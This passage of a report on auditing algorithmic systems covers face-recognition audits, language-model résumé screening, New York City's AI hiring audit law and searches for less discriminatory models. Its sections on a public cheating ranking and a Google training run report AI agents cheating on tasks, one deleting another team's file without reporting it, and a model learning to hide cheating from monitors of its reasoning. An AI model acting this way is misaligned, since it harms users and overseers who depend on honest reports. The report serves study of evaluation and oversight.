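The study carried no legal penalty, so the companies presumably acted mainly to protect their reputations and sales. Repair was probably also fairly cheap. Microsoft said it had expanded its training data and begun collecting more, with a focus on skin tone, gender and age.

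Amazon and Kairos had error rates in 2018 much like those of the named companies before the audit, which suggests that naming made the difference. But Amazon and Kairos were tested only once, so nobody knows whether their products were improving too. The comparison also involves only five companies, and the researchers didn't choose the named ones at random. The large improvement for darker-skinned women doesn't prove that vendors worked on that group in particular, because any general gain in accuracy would have removed the most errors from the group that had the most.

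### Repair of the task that was tested

Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), in *Saving Face*, examined whether the repairs extended beyond the audited task. In October 2019 they tested products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company that no earlier audit had covered. They checked five tasks, including guessing gender and estimating age to within eight years, on photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each combination of sex and lighter or darker skin. The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the groups each product handled best and worst.

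| Vendor | Guessing gender | Estimating age |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 | 29.47 |
| Amazon | 0.50 | 29.10 |
| Clarifai | 19.10 | 11.21 |

Darker-skinned women were the worst-served group in all six comparisons. Microsoft and Amazon had nearly closed the gap on the task researchers had publicly criticized them for, while Clarifai still had a gap like those in the original audit. On age, which nobody had audited, Microsoft and Amazon had gaps of almost 30 points. Raji and colleagues concluded that outside audits may push companies to fix only the tasks the audits cover.

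Amazon's result is useful because the company was in the comparison group in 2018. Researchers named it in January 2019, it released an updated version of its product, and by October its gender gap was tiny. But the celebrity photographs may have been an easy test, since Amazon's product could already identify 87% of the people in them by name.

The evidence that vendors fixed only the tested task is weaker than the table suggests. Estimating age is harder than guessing gender, and all three products did worst at it. Nobody had measured the age gaps before, so they may have shrunk as well. On the other three tasks, Microsoft's and Amazon's gaps were all below 10 points. Each group also had only 20 people, so a few celebrities who look young for their age could noticeably shift the result.

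Still, a vendor has a reason to improve the results that outsiders publish. If a newspaper reported that a résumé screen rejected older applicants more often than younger ones, the vendor could retrain it until that gap closed without checking how it treated disabled applicants.

### Vendors that withdrew products

Some vendors later gave up products or customers instead of improving accuracy further. In June 2020 IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose face recognition and analysis software. Within days, Amazon suspended police use of its face recognition for a year, a ban it later extended indefinitely, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell the technology to US police departments until a federal law governed it. Critics of these products had drawn much of their evidence from the audits. But all three announcements came during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so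 the audits alone can't explain the timing.

Two years later Microsoft announced that it would retire the features that guessed a person's gender, age and emotional state. These included the gender classifier it had repaired in 2018 and the age estimates that had done so badly in 2019. Raji and colleagues had argued that equal accuracy wouldn't make gender classification harmless, because it excludes transgender and non-binary people even when it works as designed.

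In 2019, a privacy group complained to the Federal Trade Commission about HireVue, which sells software for assessing recorded job interviews. HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analyzing applicants' faces. It said the visual analysis added little to its predictions, so the company probably lost little by dropping it. Withdrawal would be much harder for a vendor whose whole product depends on the flawed part.

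### How often companies respond

Gender Shades may be unusual in having led to repairs. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 341 academic studies along with audits by journalists, regulators, law firms and others, and concluded that only some led to consequences such as a redesign or a recall.

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined how companies responded to tests of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Stephen Casper and three coauthors collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports and judged that 179 showed a significant risk. For 154 of those 179, or 86%, they found no public record of the company making a specific and proportionate change in response.

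That figure probably overstates how often companies did nothing. The researchers counted a response only if the company described it publicly and linked it to the finding, and a company worried about liability may prefer to fix a flaw quietly. A search of public statements misses quiet repairs, but a retest can detect them. If nobody retests the model, customers can't tell whether a company that said nothing fixed the flaw.

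### Language models that screen résumés

Employers can now ask a general-purpose language model to score applicants, and researchers have tested such models by changing the names on résumés. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang, Lin and Tai, 2025) tested five models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta on about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs. The models generally gave women higher scores than similarly qualified men, but Black men lower scores. At a given cutoff score, the differences would change an applicant's chance of being hired by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points.

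*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that interview rates differed by up to 12% when prompts included details that a real employer might add, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. These differences appeared even when the instructions warned against bias. The models favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men, which would also be unlawful because Title VII protects applicants of every race and both sexes. Earlier experiments without these added details had suggested that a simple instruction not to discriminate could remove the bias.

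The two studies used different models, résumés and instructions, so they can't show whether vendors repaired a bias against Black men, or overcorrected for it, from one generation of models to the next. To find out, someone would have to give the same résumés and instructions to successive versions, as Raji and Buolamwini did with their portraits. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since, and the results for the old ones don't apply to them.

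Karvonen and Marks also repaired some models themselves by finding the patterns inside each model that represented race and sex and neutralizing them while the model ran. This usually brought the gap below 1%, and always below 2.5%, with little loss of performance. They could do this only with models whose internal workings were public. A vendor could try it on its own closed model, so at least one kind of repair may be much cheaper than the $4 million used in the earlier examples.

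A test of the underlying model still provides little evidence of how it behaves when a particular employer uses it. If a company description can change the result, the test has to include the employer's own instructions and cutoffs.

### A public ranking of models that cheat

On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a more regular public comparison that publishes results by name for new AI models on 17 safety benchmarks. One benchmark measures how often AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, cheat to complete ordinary work. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, and did not report the deletion.

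The test covers 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan runs each version of a scenario five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Among 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. The margins of error are wide. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, but its true rate could plausibly be from 1.2% to 7.8%. A customer can therefore tell the best models from the worst, but can't reliably rank the best ones.

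Some newer models cheated much less often than older ones from the same company. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%. The ranking can't have caused these improvements because the companies released the models before it appeared. But the improvements show that vendors can reduce cheating a great deal, which makes it harder for the worst performers to argue that the problem is unavoidable. Their next models' scores will help show whether naming them leads to repair.

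Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. Secrecy matters more for a repeated ranking than for a single study, since a vendor that knows the questions can improve its score without improving anything else. But it also makes it harder for a vendor with a bad score to check the test for mistakes.

The company itself pays for the tracker and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. But as Faisal reports, it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it may be ranking some of its own customers.

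### A measure that improved while the flaw got worse

Private questions don't help if a test measures the wrong thing. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) from Google gives an example. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read that text for signs of cheating. In one small training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for cheating to the written reasoning as well. The run was not part of any model it released.

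*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results showing that, over the course of training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its answers that indicated cheating became 26% more common. The share of cheating that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If actual cheating rose as much as those features did, the amount of unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned its cheating about as often as before.

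Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have reported a large improvement. Anyone who tracked only firings could have made the same mistake when employers replaced firings of Black men with layoffs after 1991. In both cases, the measure improved because the conduct shifted to a form that wasn't being measured.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the result to explain why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. An outside tester can apply a similar lesson by checking what an agent did to the files, or whom a résumé screen rejected, instead of relying on the system's own explanation. Some cheating will still go unnoticed. The UK's AI Security Institute uses a language model to read other models' reasoning and actions, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting cheating rates as minimum estimates because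 the monitor can miss cases.

### Why retests cost less on software, and what stands in the way

A test of one large employer can take more than 13,000 applications, but a language model will score that many résumés in an afternoon. If each résumé takes 1,500 tokens (word fragments) and the vendor charges $3 per million tokens, the whole test costs about $60. The tester would also need fewer résumés, because she can submit the same one twice with only the name changed, and differences in timing or a recruiter's mood can't affect the result. The model's scores may vary between runs, but she can average them.

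The second test takes little extra work because the résumés and instructions already exist. She can run it the day a new version comes out. Kline and colleagues needed about a year and a half to test their 108 employers, and they would have to find thousands of new vacancies to repeat the test.

This advantage depends on access. Microsoft, IBM and Megvii sold their face-analysis products to anyone who opened an account, so the researchers didn't need permission. But vendors usually sell hiring software to employers, so an outside tester again has to send applications one at a time. Birhane and colleagues add that outside auditors have no legal protection and may face retaliation from the companies they criticize.

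Access to frontier models is better but still limited. Anyone can question the public versions, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most outside evaluators have not been able to examine developers' live internal systems. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. This access should reveal problems that no outsider could find, but Anthropic can presumably end it because the arrangement is voluntary.

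An evaluator who fears losing access has a reason to go easy on the company. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and others, tries to limit this pressure. It calls for evaluators to keep full control over what they publish, disclose the terms of their access, refuse any payment that depends on their findings, and have no other significant business with the company. The same problem is worse in audits that a firm pays for.

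Frequent new versions make retests more necessary and harder to interpret. Gray Swan's newest reports cover five models from OpenAI and Google dated between November 10 and 18, 2026, so a test result can be out of date within weeks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that companies often update their systems without giving outside evaluators the access they need to reassess the risks. A vendor can also use a new version to dismiss criticism of the old one. When Raji and Buolamwini published their results, Amazon objected that they hadn't tested its latest version.

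Customers may not be using the latest version. An employer that has validated one version of a résumé screen has a reason to keep it for years. A retest of the new release could then show that the vendor had repaired the flaw, while the old version continued to reject the same applicants. To find out whether the repair helped those applicants, testers need to know which version each employer runs, and the vendor needs to keep old versions available for testing.

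## Audits that firms commission of their own AI systems

A firm that commissions an audit of its own system can give the auditor what outside testers usually lack: the model, the applicants' records, and a list of which customers run which version. But the firm also picks and pays the auditor, and usually decides what to test and how much to publish. Employers had similar freedom after 1964, because Congress banned discrimination without defining it or explaining how a firm could show it had stopped.

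### How paperwork became a legal defense

Personnel departments wrote equal opportunity policies, organized training and set up complaint procedures, but much of this was symbolic compliance. Dobbin and Kalev recount that the number of personnel specialists grew tenfold between 1960 and 2000, while the labor force only tripled.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman and her colleagues argued that these measures then changed the law. Firms facing a vague law copy one another's programs until most have the same ones. Judges and regulators, who also lack a clear standard, come to treat having those programs as complying with the law. Edelman and her colleagues called this the "endogeneity" of law, because the firms the law is supposed to govern end up deciding what it requires.

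The response to sexual harassment followed this sequence. In 1977, thirteen years after the Civil Rights Act, federal judges defined harassment as a form of discrimination. Personnel officers responded by promoting grievance procedures, which had spread widely by 1997. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled that having such a procedure could help protect an employer in court. Studies of the federal civil service had already shown that the procedures provoked retaliation without reducing harassment.

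Dobbin and Kalev cite research finding that judges routinely side with employers that have popular programs, without examining the programs "in any meaningful way." Regulators were sometimes more demanding, especially those who inspected federal contractors in the 1970s. But when a court accepts a program without examining it, the firm risks less by leaving a flaw in place, so it has less reason to fix it.

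### Programs that worked and programs that backfired

Some employer programs changed who became a manager. The table gives results that Dobbin and Kalev collected, mostly from their own studies comparing firms before and after the firms adopted each program. The percentages are relative, so a 10% fall would take Black women from 2.0% of managers to 1.8%.

| Program | Change in each group's presence in management |
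|---|---|
| Mandatory diversity training for managers | Black women −10%; Asian American men and women −4% to −5% |
| Harassment training | White women −5% |
| Written job tests for managers | White women, and Black, Hispanic and Asian American men and women, −8% to −16% |
| Performance ratings | White women −4% |
| Civil rights grievance procedures | White women, Black and Hispanic men and women, and Asian American men, −4% to −11% |
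| Special college recruitment | White women, and all minority groups except Hispanic women, +8% to +15% |
| Mentoring | Black women, and Hispanic and Asian American men and women, +15% to more than +35% |
| Diversity task forces | White, Black, Hispanic and Asian American women, at least +12% |

Training helped none of the underrepresented groups, and the representation of most groups fell after firms introduced grievance procedures. Dobbin and Kalev think these programs failed because managers resented being blamed for bias. Recruitment and mentoring programs instead involved managers in finding and promoting people. A task force made managers explain their decisions to colleagues who had seen the personnel data, but only about a fifth of medium and large firms had one.

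A firm may set up a grievance procedure because it is already in trouble, or start mentoring because a new chief executive cares about the subject. The researchers tried to rule out such explanations by checking whether the changes began before the program did. As in the studies of lawsuits, something else could have changed at the same time, but it would be a strange coincidence if such events so often made mentoring look better and grievance procedures look worse.

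Outside scrutiny also seems to matter. Several programs that could fail or backfire elsewhere worked better at federal contractors, whose records the government could inspect.

Job tests are the program most like hiring software. Researchers found that managers ignored test scores that didn't fit their stereotypes. An auditor who examined only the test would have missed this.

### What New York City requires

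New York City's Local Law 144 is the main attempt so far to make employers commission audits of AI systems. Employers may not use an automated employment decision tool in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city enacted the law in 2021 and began enforcing it on July 5, 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the agency responsible.

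The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring or promotion. Under the agency's rules, a tool meets that test if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. An employer is therefore covered if it gives a résumé score 40% of the weight and three other criteria 20% each, but not if it uses the same software and gives the score 30% and two other criteria 35% each.

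The employer makes this judgment itself, and Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that the law provides no formal way to challenge it.

The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool selects applicants, the auditor compares selection rates. If it gives them scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law doesn't require any test for age or disability bias.

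Comparing how many men and women score above the median can be misleading because employers often want only the top few. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and each group's scores form a bell curve of the same width, but the women's average is a quarter of a standard deviation lower. About 550 men and 450 women score above the median, so the impact ratio is 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top 200, about 122 will be men and 78 will be women, a ratio of 0.64. The employer's actual use of the tool would then fail the four-fifths rule even though the published audit satisfies it.

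The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Applicants can ask for another way to be assessed, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless some other law requires it.

Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant, so nobody can calculate the most a firm could owe. A single violation fined at the highest rate for a full year would cost $547,500.

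Local Law 144 does not require employers to fix anything, whatever the audit finds. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.4, keep using the tool, and comply fully with the law, although the figure would help anyone suing under another law. By contrast, Illinois amendments that took effect in January 2026 prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require notices, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026).

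### What employers published

In the fall of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell students look for audits and notices on the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, including 14 reports and 12 notices among the 267 employers with openings in New York City at the time. These rates may be too high, because the researchers drew their sample from a list that included employers they already knew had posted audits.

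Wright and colleagues couldn't say how many of the employers without a posted audit had broken the law. Such an employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool wasn't covered, or might be hiding a bad result. They call this "null compliance." Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors whom Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report showing ratios below 0.8, possibly because it had stopped using the tool in the city.

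Employers have a plausible reason to hold back bad results. They fear creating evidence that could be used against them, which also discourages them from testing at all. Wright and colleagues argue that a federal case could cost much more than the city's fines. The settlement they cite, $365,000 paid by the tutoring company iTutorGroup, was smaller than a year of maximum fines. But an employer that expects the city never to fine it will still prefer to keep a bad result private.

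Other employers stopped using the tools. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some did so even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Local Law 144 doesn't require anyone to audit the human recruiters who make the decisions instead.

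### What the published audits measured

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex.

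This figure is compatible with nine in 386, though it looks much worse. The 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues examined contained about 30 ratios each, so even if only one ratio in 40 is low, many audits will include one. Some of the groups were also small, and a single low ratio among 30 could be due to chance.

Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool advances 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9. Another 200 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 200 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would fall from 0.45 to 0.30 and the ratio to 0.6. If all were women whom it advanced, the ratio would rise to about 1.27.

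Gerchick and colleagues used this method to calculate that 70% of the impact ratios could actually be below 0.8. They acknowledge that this is a worst case. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the others in race and sex, the share fell to 28%.

Some audits provided almost no information about the tool. The law lets auditors use artificial test data when an employer has too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports used such data. In at least one, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. With enough applicants, random scores produce ratios close to 1 whatever the real software does.

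Auditors can also pool data from many employers that use the same tool, which gives them larger samples but can hide the effect of one employer's cutoff score. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue tools that seemed to include results from the same analyses. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit.

The audits also don't show whether anyone repaired a tool. Gerchick and colleagues could match only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 to a report from 2024. Even for those 13, they often had no version number to show whether the vendor had changed the software, and some of the later reports appeared to reuse the earlier year's data. An improved ratio could reflect a better model or just a different set of applicants.

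### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the right agency, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer instead. The agency received very few complaints, but the test calls suggest that this count is a poor measure of how many people had one.

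The agency had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some involving doubts about the auditors' independence and the quality of their data. All 32 came from lists of companies that had published audits, so the agency was checking the employers that had complied most openly.

The agency replied that it had no evidence of widespread violations and too few resources to do more than respond to complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a summary by Timko and Schmidt from DCI Consulting, which sells these audits. It promised to check whether employers renewed their audits each year and to ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it refused to set up a process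 for finding violations without a complaint or to fully investigate the Comptroller's 17 cases.

Mayor Zohran Mamdani increased the agency's budget and staff in 2026, and it now has a research and analytics division. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their hiring tools before the agency contacts them, though it describes Levine's priorities as ranging from pricing and subscriptions to algorithms and worker protection. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that his AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws.

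The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. Better enforcement and a good study would help, but employers would still decide whether their tools count and could leave a flaw in place after reporting it.

### HireVue's audit

Local Law 144 specifies what an auditor must calculate, but a vendor that commissions an audit voluntarily can also choose what the audit examines. In January 2021 HireVue, a video-interview company, publicized an audit by ORCAA, a consulting firm it had hired, as evidence that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. Alex Engler, a Brookings Institution researcher who read the report, wrote that the auditors had examined one particular use of the product, but not the facial analysis or the predictions of job performance that critics had objected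 to.

The auditors may have done that limited job well. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites the case as an example of how a company that controls publication can distort even a hired consultant's work. It adds that critics have accused HireVue of using fairness to distract from harder questions, such as whether its product measures anything useful. Excellent impact ratios would not show that it does, since randomly assigned interview scores would have them too.

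Vendors and auditors in New York have made similar claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases," but did not publish how many applicants were in each group. One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit where that auditor failed a tool. If judges come to accept such audits the way they accepted grievance procedures, a vendor could use a pass as a legal defense without having fixed anything.

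### Making auditors more independent

An experiment on factory pollution provides the best evidence that the auditor's incentives matter. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories then cut pollution.

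The factories had a legal limit, and a regulator could punish them for exceeding it. New York's employers face no required impact ratio and no penalty for a low one, so more honest audits alone might change little there. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could set a minimum ratio. But if employers still chose and paid their auditors, the Gujarat results suggest that auditors would report many tools as scoring just above it.

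Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health care and environmental protection, and recommended borrowing several of their features. One is accreditation, which would let a regulator exclude auditors who do careless or dishonest work. Accredited auditors would still want to please their clients, so Raji and colleagues also recommended rules on who selects and pays the auditor.

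Accreditation also requires an agreed method. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that New York's rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), practicing auditors propose checking systems against a fixed list of criteria. That would make an auditor's omissions easier to spot, though people who sell audits would have an interest in what goes on the list.

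Gerchick and colleagues want employers to file every audit with the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place and keep the old ones. Each audit would list the tool's version and the dates of the data. Researchers could then check whether a vendor's new release had improved the ratios, and an employer could no longer quietly replace a bad report. A register would still miss employers that decide the law doesn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues want to close that gap by having the law cover any system that scores or ranks applicants, however little weight the employer claims to give it.

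Auditors also need a right of access to the systems they audit. Most employers lease their tools from vendors, so neither they nor their auditors can usually see the model or its training data. An auditor who has only the tool's scores can find a disparity but will struggle to tell the vendor what causes it.

### Objections about cost and confidentiality

More demanding audits would cost more, which would burden small employers most. An auditor could instead examine the vendor's model once, with the vendor's customers sharing the bill. Each customer would still need a cheaper check of its own cutoff and applicants, since pooled results can hide what happens at one employer. Assigning auditors and running a register would also take public staff, and New York's agency already blames its weak enforcement on a lack of resources. A fee on vendors or employers could pay for both, much as the central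 fund paid the auditors in Gujarat.

Vendors can also object that access would expose trade secrets. Raji and colleagues found that every audit system they surveyed gives auditors some access to otherwise confidential information. An auditor of hiring software could likewise examine the model under a duty of secrecy and publish only the results.

Employers are more likely to worry about the results themselves. DLA Piper suggests that they consider having outside lawyers review their existing audits under legal privilege, which could keep opponents in a lawsuit from obtaining the findings. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has offered a safe harbor to employers that publish audits under a local law. A safe harbor would probably lead to more bad results being published. But if employers could qualify just by having an audit, the audit would work like the harassment grievance procedures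 that courts accepted in 1998. Lawmakers could avoid this by protecting only employers that publish a bad result, get the tool repaired within a fixed time, and have it retested by an auditor they didn't choose.

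## The legal duty to find a less discriminatory alternative

New York City's audit law lets an employer keep using a hiring tool after publishing a bad audit result. Disparate impact law can require more, because an employer may lose a case over an effective tool if a less discriminatory one would have worked about as well.

### The three-step test

A disparate impact case under Title VII has three steps. The worker shows that a practice causes a disparity, usually by comparing selection rates. The employer then has to show that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity." If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a practice that serves the employer's purpose comparably well with a smaller disparity.

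The last step makes an employer's liability depend on whether it refused to fix the problem. An employer may keep a tool that rejects Black applicants at a much higher rate than others if nothing better is available, but not if it has refused a workable replacement.

The worker has to find that replacement. This is hard with AI systems because the simple methods require the trained model or a large part of its training data, as *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) points out. She can demand these once her lawsuit is under way, but she must pay an expert to analyze them. An employer that has never looked for an alternative can also argue that it hasn't refused one, which gives firms another reason not to look.

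Black, Koepke and Kim (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that the employer should do the searching. In their reading, a firm can't call a model necessary if it could have found an equally accurate and less discriminatory one with reasonable effort, so the search becomes part of the employer's burden at the second step. The Uniform Guidelines of 1978 also tell employers to look for alternatives when they validate a test. Giving employers this duty would also be cheaper, because the vendor already has the model, the data and the engineers.

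### How employers responded to *Griggs*

After *Griggs*, an employer whose test screened out Black applicants could try to prove that the test predicted job performance, stop using it, or change how it scored people. There is less evidence on these responses than on lawsuits and inspections.

The Albemarle Paper Company hired a psychologist to validate its employment tests a few months before its trial. He spent half a day at the plant and designed a study that plant officials carried out without him. In 1975 the Supreme Court rejected the study, partly because it compared test scores with supervisors' vague rankings of their workers. Employers later commissioned better studies, and many industrial psychologists came to believe that general ability tests predict performance in most jobs. A good validation study therefore often gave an employer a defense for keeping its test, even though the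 study did not reduce the disparity.

Dropping a test helps only if the replacement is fairer. David Autor and David Scarborough (2008) studied a national retailer that added a computerized test in stores that had relied on informal screening. Minority applicants scored lower on average, but the test didn't measurably reduce minority hiring, and the people hired with it stayed longer. Managers using their own judgment had apparently been screening out about as many minority applicants as the test did. However, Dobbin and Kalev's review found that most underrepresented groups became less represented in management after firms adopted written tests for managers, so some employers were probably fairer without them.

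Adjusting scores by group removed the disparity most reliably. In the 1980s the US Employment Service, which refers job seekers to employers, encouraged state offices to rank applicants on its aptitude test only against others in their racial or ethnic group. If one group's average is a standard deviation below another's, a cutoff that passes the top 20% of the higher-scoring group passes only about 3% of the lower-scoring one. Ranking within each group passes 20% of both. In 1989 a National Research Council panel supported score adjustments because the test predicted performance only modestly and its mistakes disproportionately affected capable minority applicants. Opponents considered the adjustments a quota, and Congress banned them in 1991.

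### Why equally accurate models can treat groups differently

A vendor that can't add points by race can still look for a different model. Training involves many random choices, such as which records the model learns from and in what order. Two models trained in the same way will mostly give similar scores to the strongest and weakest applicants but may score the borderline ones differently. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that there will often be many equally accurate ways to select people, some with more disparate impact than others. Researchers call this model multiplicity.

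The résumé screen advanced 60 of 200 older applicants and 100 of 200 younger ones, for an impact ratio of 0.6. Suppose 120 of the 160 people it advanced would do the job well. A retrained version makes the same decisions except near the cutoff, where it drops 15 younger applicants and advances 15 older ones instead. Ten of the 15 it drops would have done well, and so would ten of the 15 it adds. The new version still advances 160 people, 120 of whom would do well, but 75 are now older applicants and 85 are younger, so the ratio rises to 0.88.

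The vendor finds such a version by training many candidates, discarding those that perform too poorly, and choosing the one with the smallest disparity from the rest. Critics object that this search could go on forever, since the next model might always be better. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule for stopping. A firm puts a value on each unit of reduced disparity and keeps training as long as the expected gain from one more model exceeds the cost of training it. The firm can't know that gain exactly, but the method calculates an upper limit that holds with high probability, and the firm could show that limit to a court.

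In tests on public credit and housing data, each additional model after about 60 improved the result by only hundredths of a percent, and in several cases fewer than ten models were enough. Such a search should cost much less than collecting new data, though customers may still have to validate the version it produces. The rule applies only to repeating one training procedure, so a firm can't use it to judge whether better data or different inputs would have helped more.

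An improvement on test data may also disappear in use. Suppose the vendor trains 60 versions of the résumé screen and tests each on a different sample of 200 older and 200 younger applicants. Even if every version really advances younger applicants 10 percentage points more often, the version with the smallest gap in testing will probably show almost none. The vendor can catch this by testing that version again on applicants it didn't use in the search.

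Missing outcomes are harder to deal with. An employer learns how well people perform only if it hires them. In the example, the old model had rejected the 15 added older applicants, so nobody would know that ten of them would do well. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a statistical test for whether a less discriminatory alternative exists when the data include outcomes only for the people selected. Better statistics can measure this uncertainty, but to remove it, an employer has to hire some of the people its model would reject.

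### How lenders search

Lenders have more experience with these searches than employers do. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act ban discrimination in lending, and regulators have long applied a similar three-step test. Unlike most employers, many lenders also undergo regular government examinations, including by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB).

Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about this work. Every interviewee at a lender covered by the law described a dedicated fair lending team. Interviewees said lenders did the work much more because of examinations than because of private lawsuits. One said the search for alternatives was "really probably more to avoid an unpleasant fair lending exam." This fits Kalev and Dobbin's finding that early government inspections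 changed employers more than lawsuits did. However, interviews can't measure how much discrimination the examinations prevented.

The searches were often weak. Most interviewees described removing one input at a time and retraining the model, which several considered useless for complex models. A few firms built thousands of candidate models and accepted a performance loss of 1% to 2%, while others accepted no loss. One interviewee said modelers would argue that a change of a millionth in an accuracy score was meaningful. Another complained that lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, but refused a similar loss to reduce a disparity.

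The fair lending team usually only gave advice, and business executives decided whether to adopt an alternative. An engineer said that wanting to show a regulator that the firm had searched was very different from wanting to find something better. A search done for the first reason is symbolic compliance. Examiners can get firms to search, but if they mostly check the paperwork, a firm may only get better at justifying its decision to keep the old model.

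### The Upstart monitorship

The fullest public account of a search concerns Upstart, a company whose AI model approves and prices loans for many banks and investors. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, criticized Upstart for using data on applicants' education. The group claimed that a hypothetical Howard University graduate would pay almost $3,500 more on a five-year loan than a similar New York University graduate, according to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*. Upstart disputed the findings.

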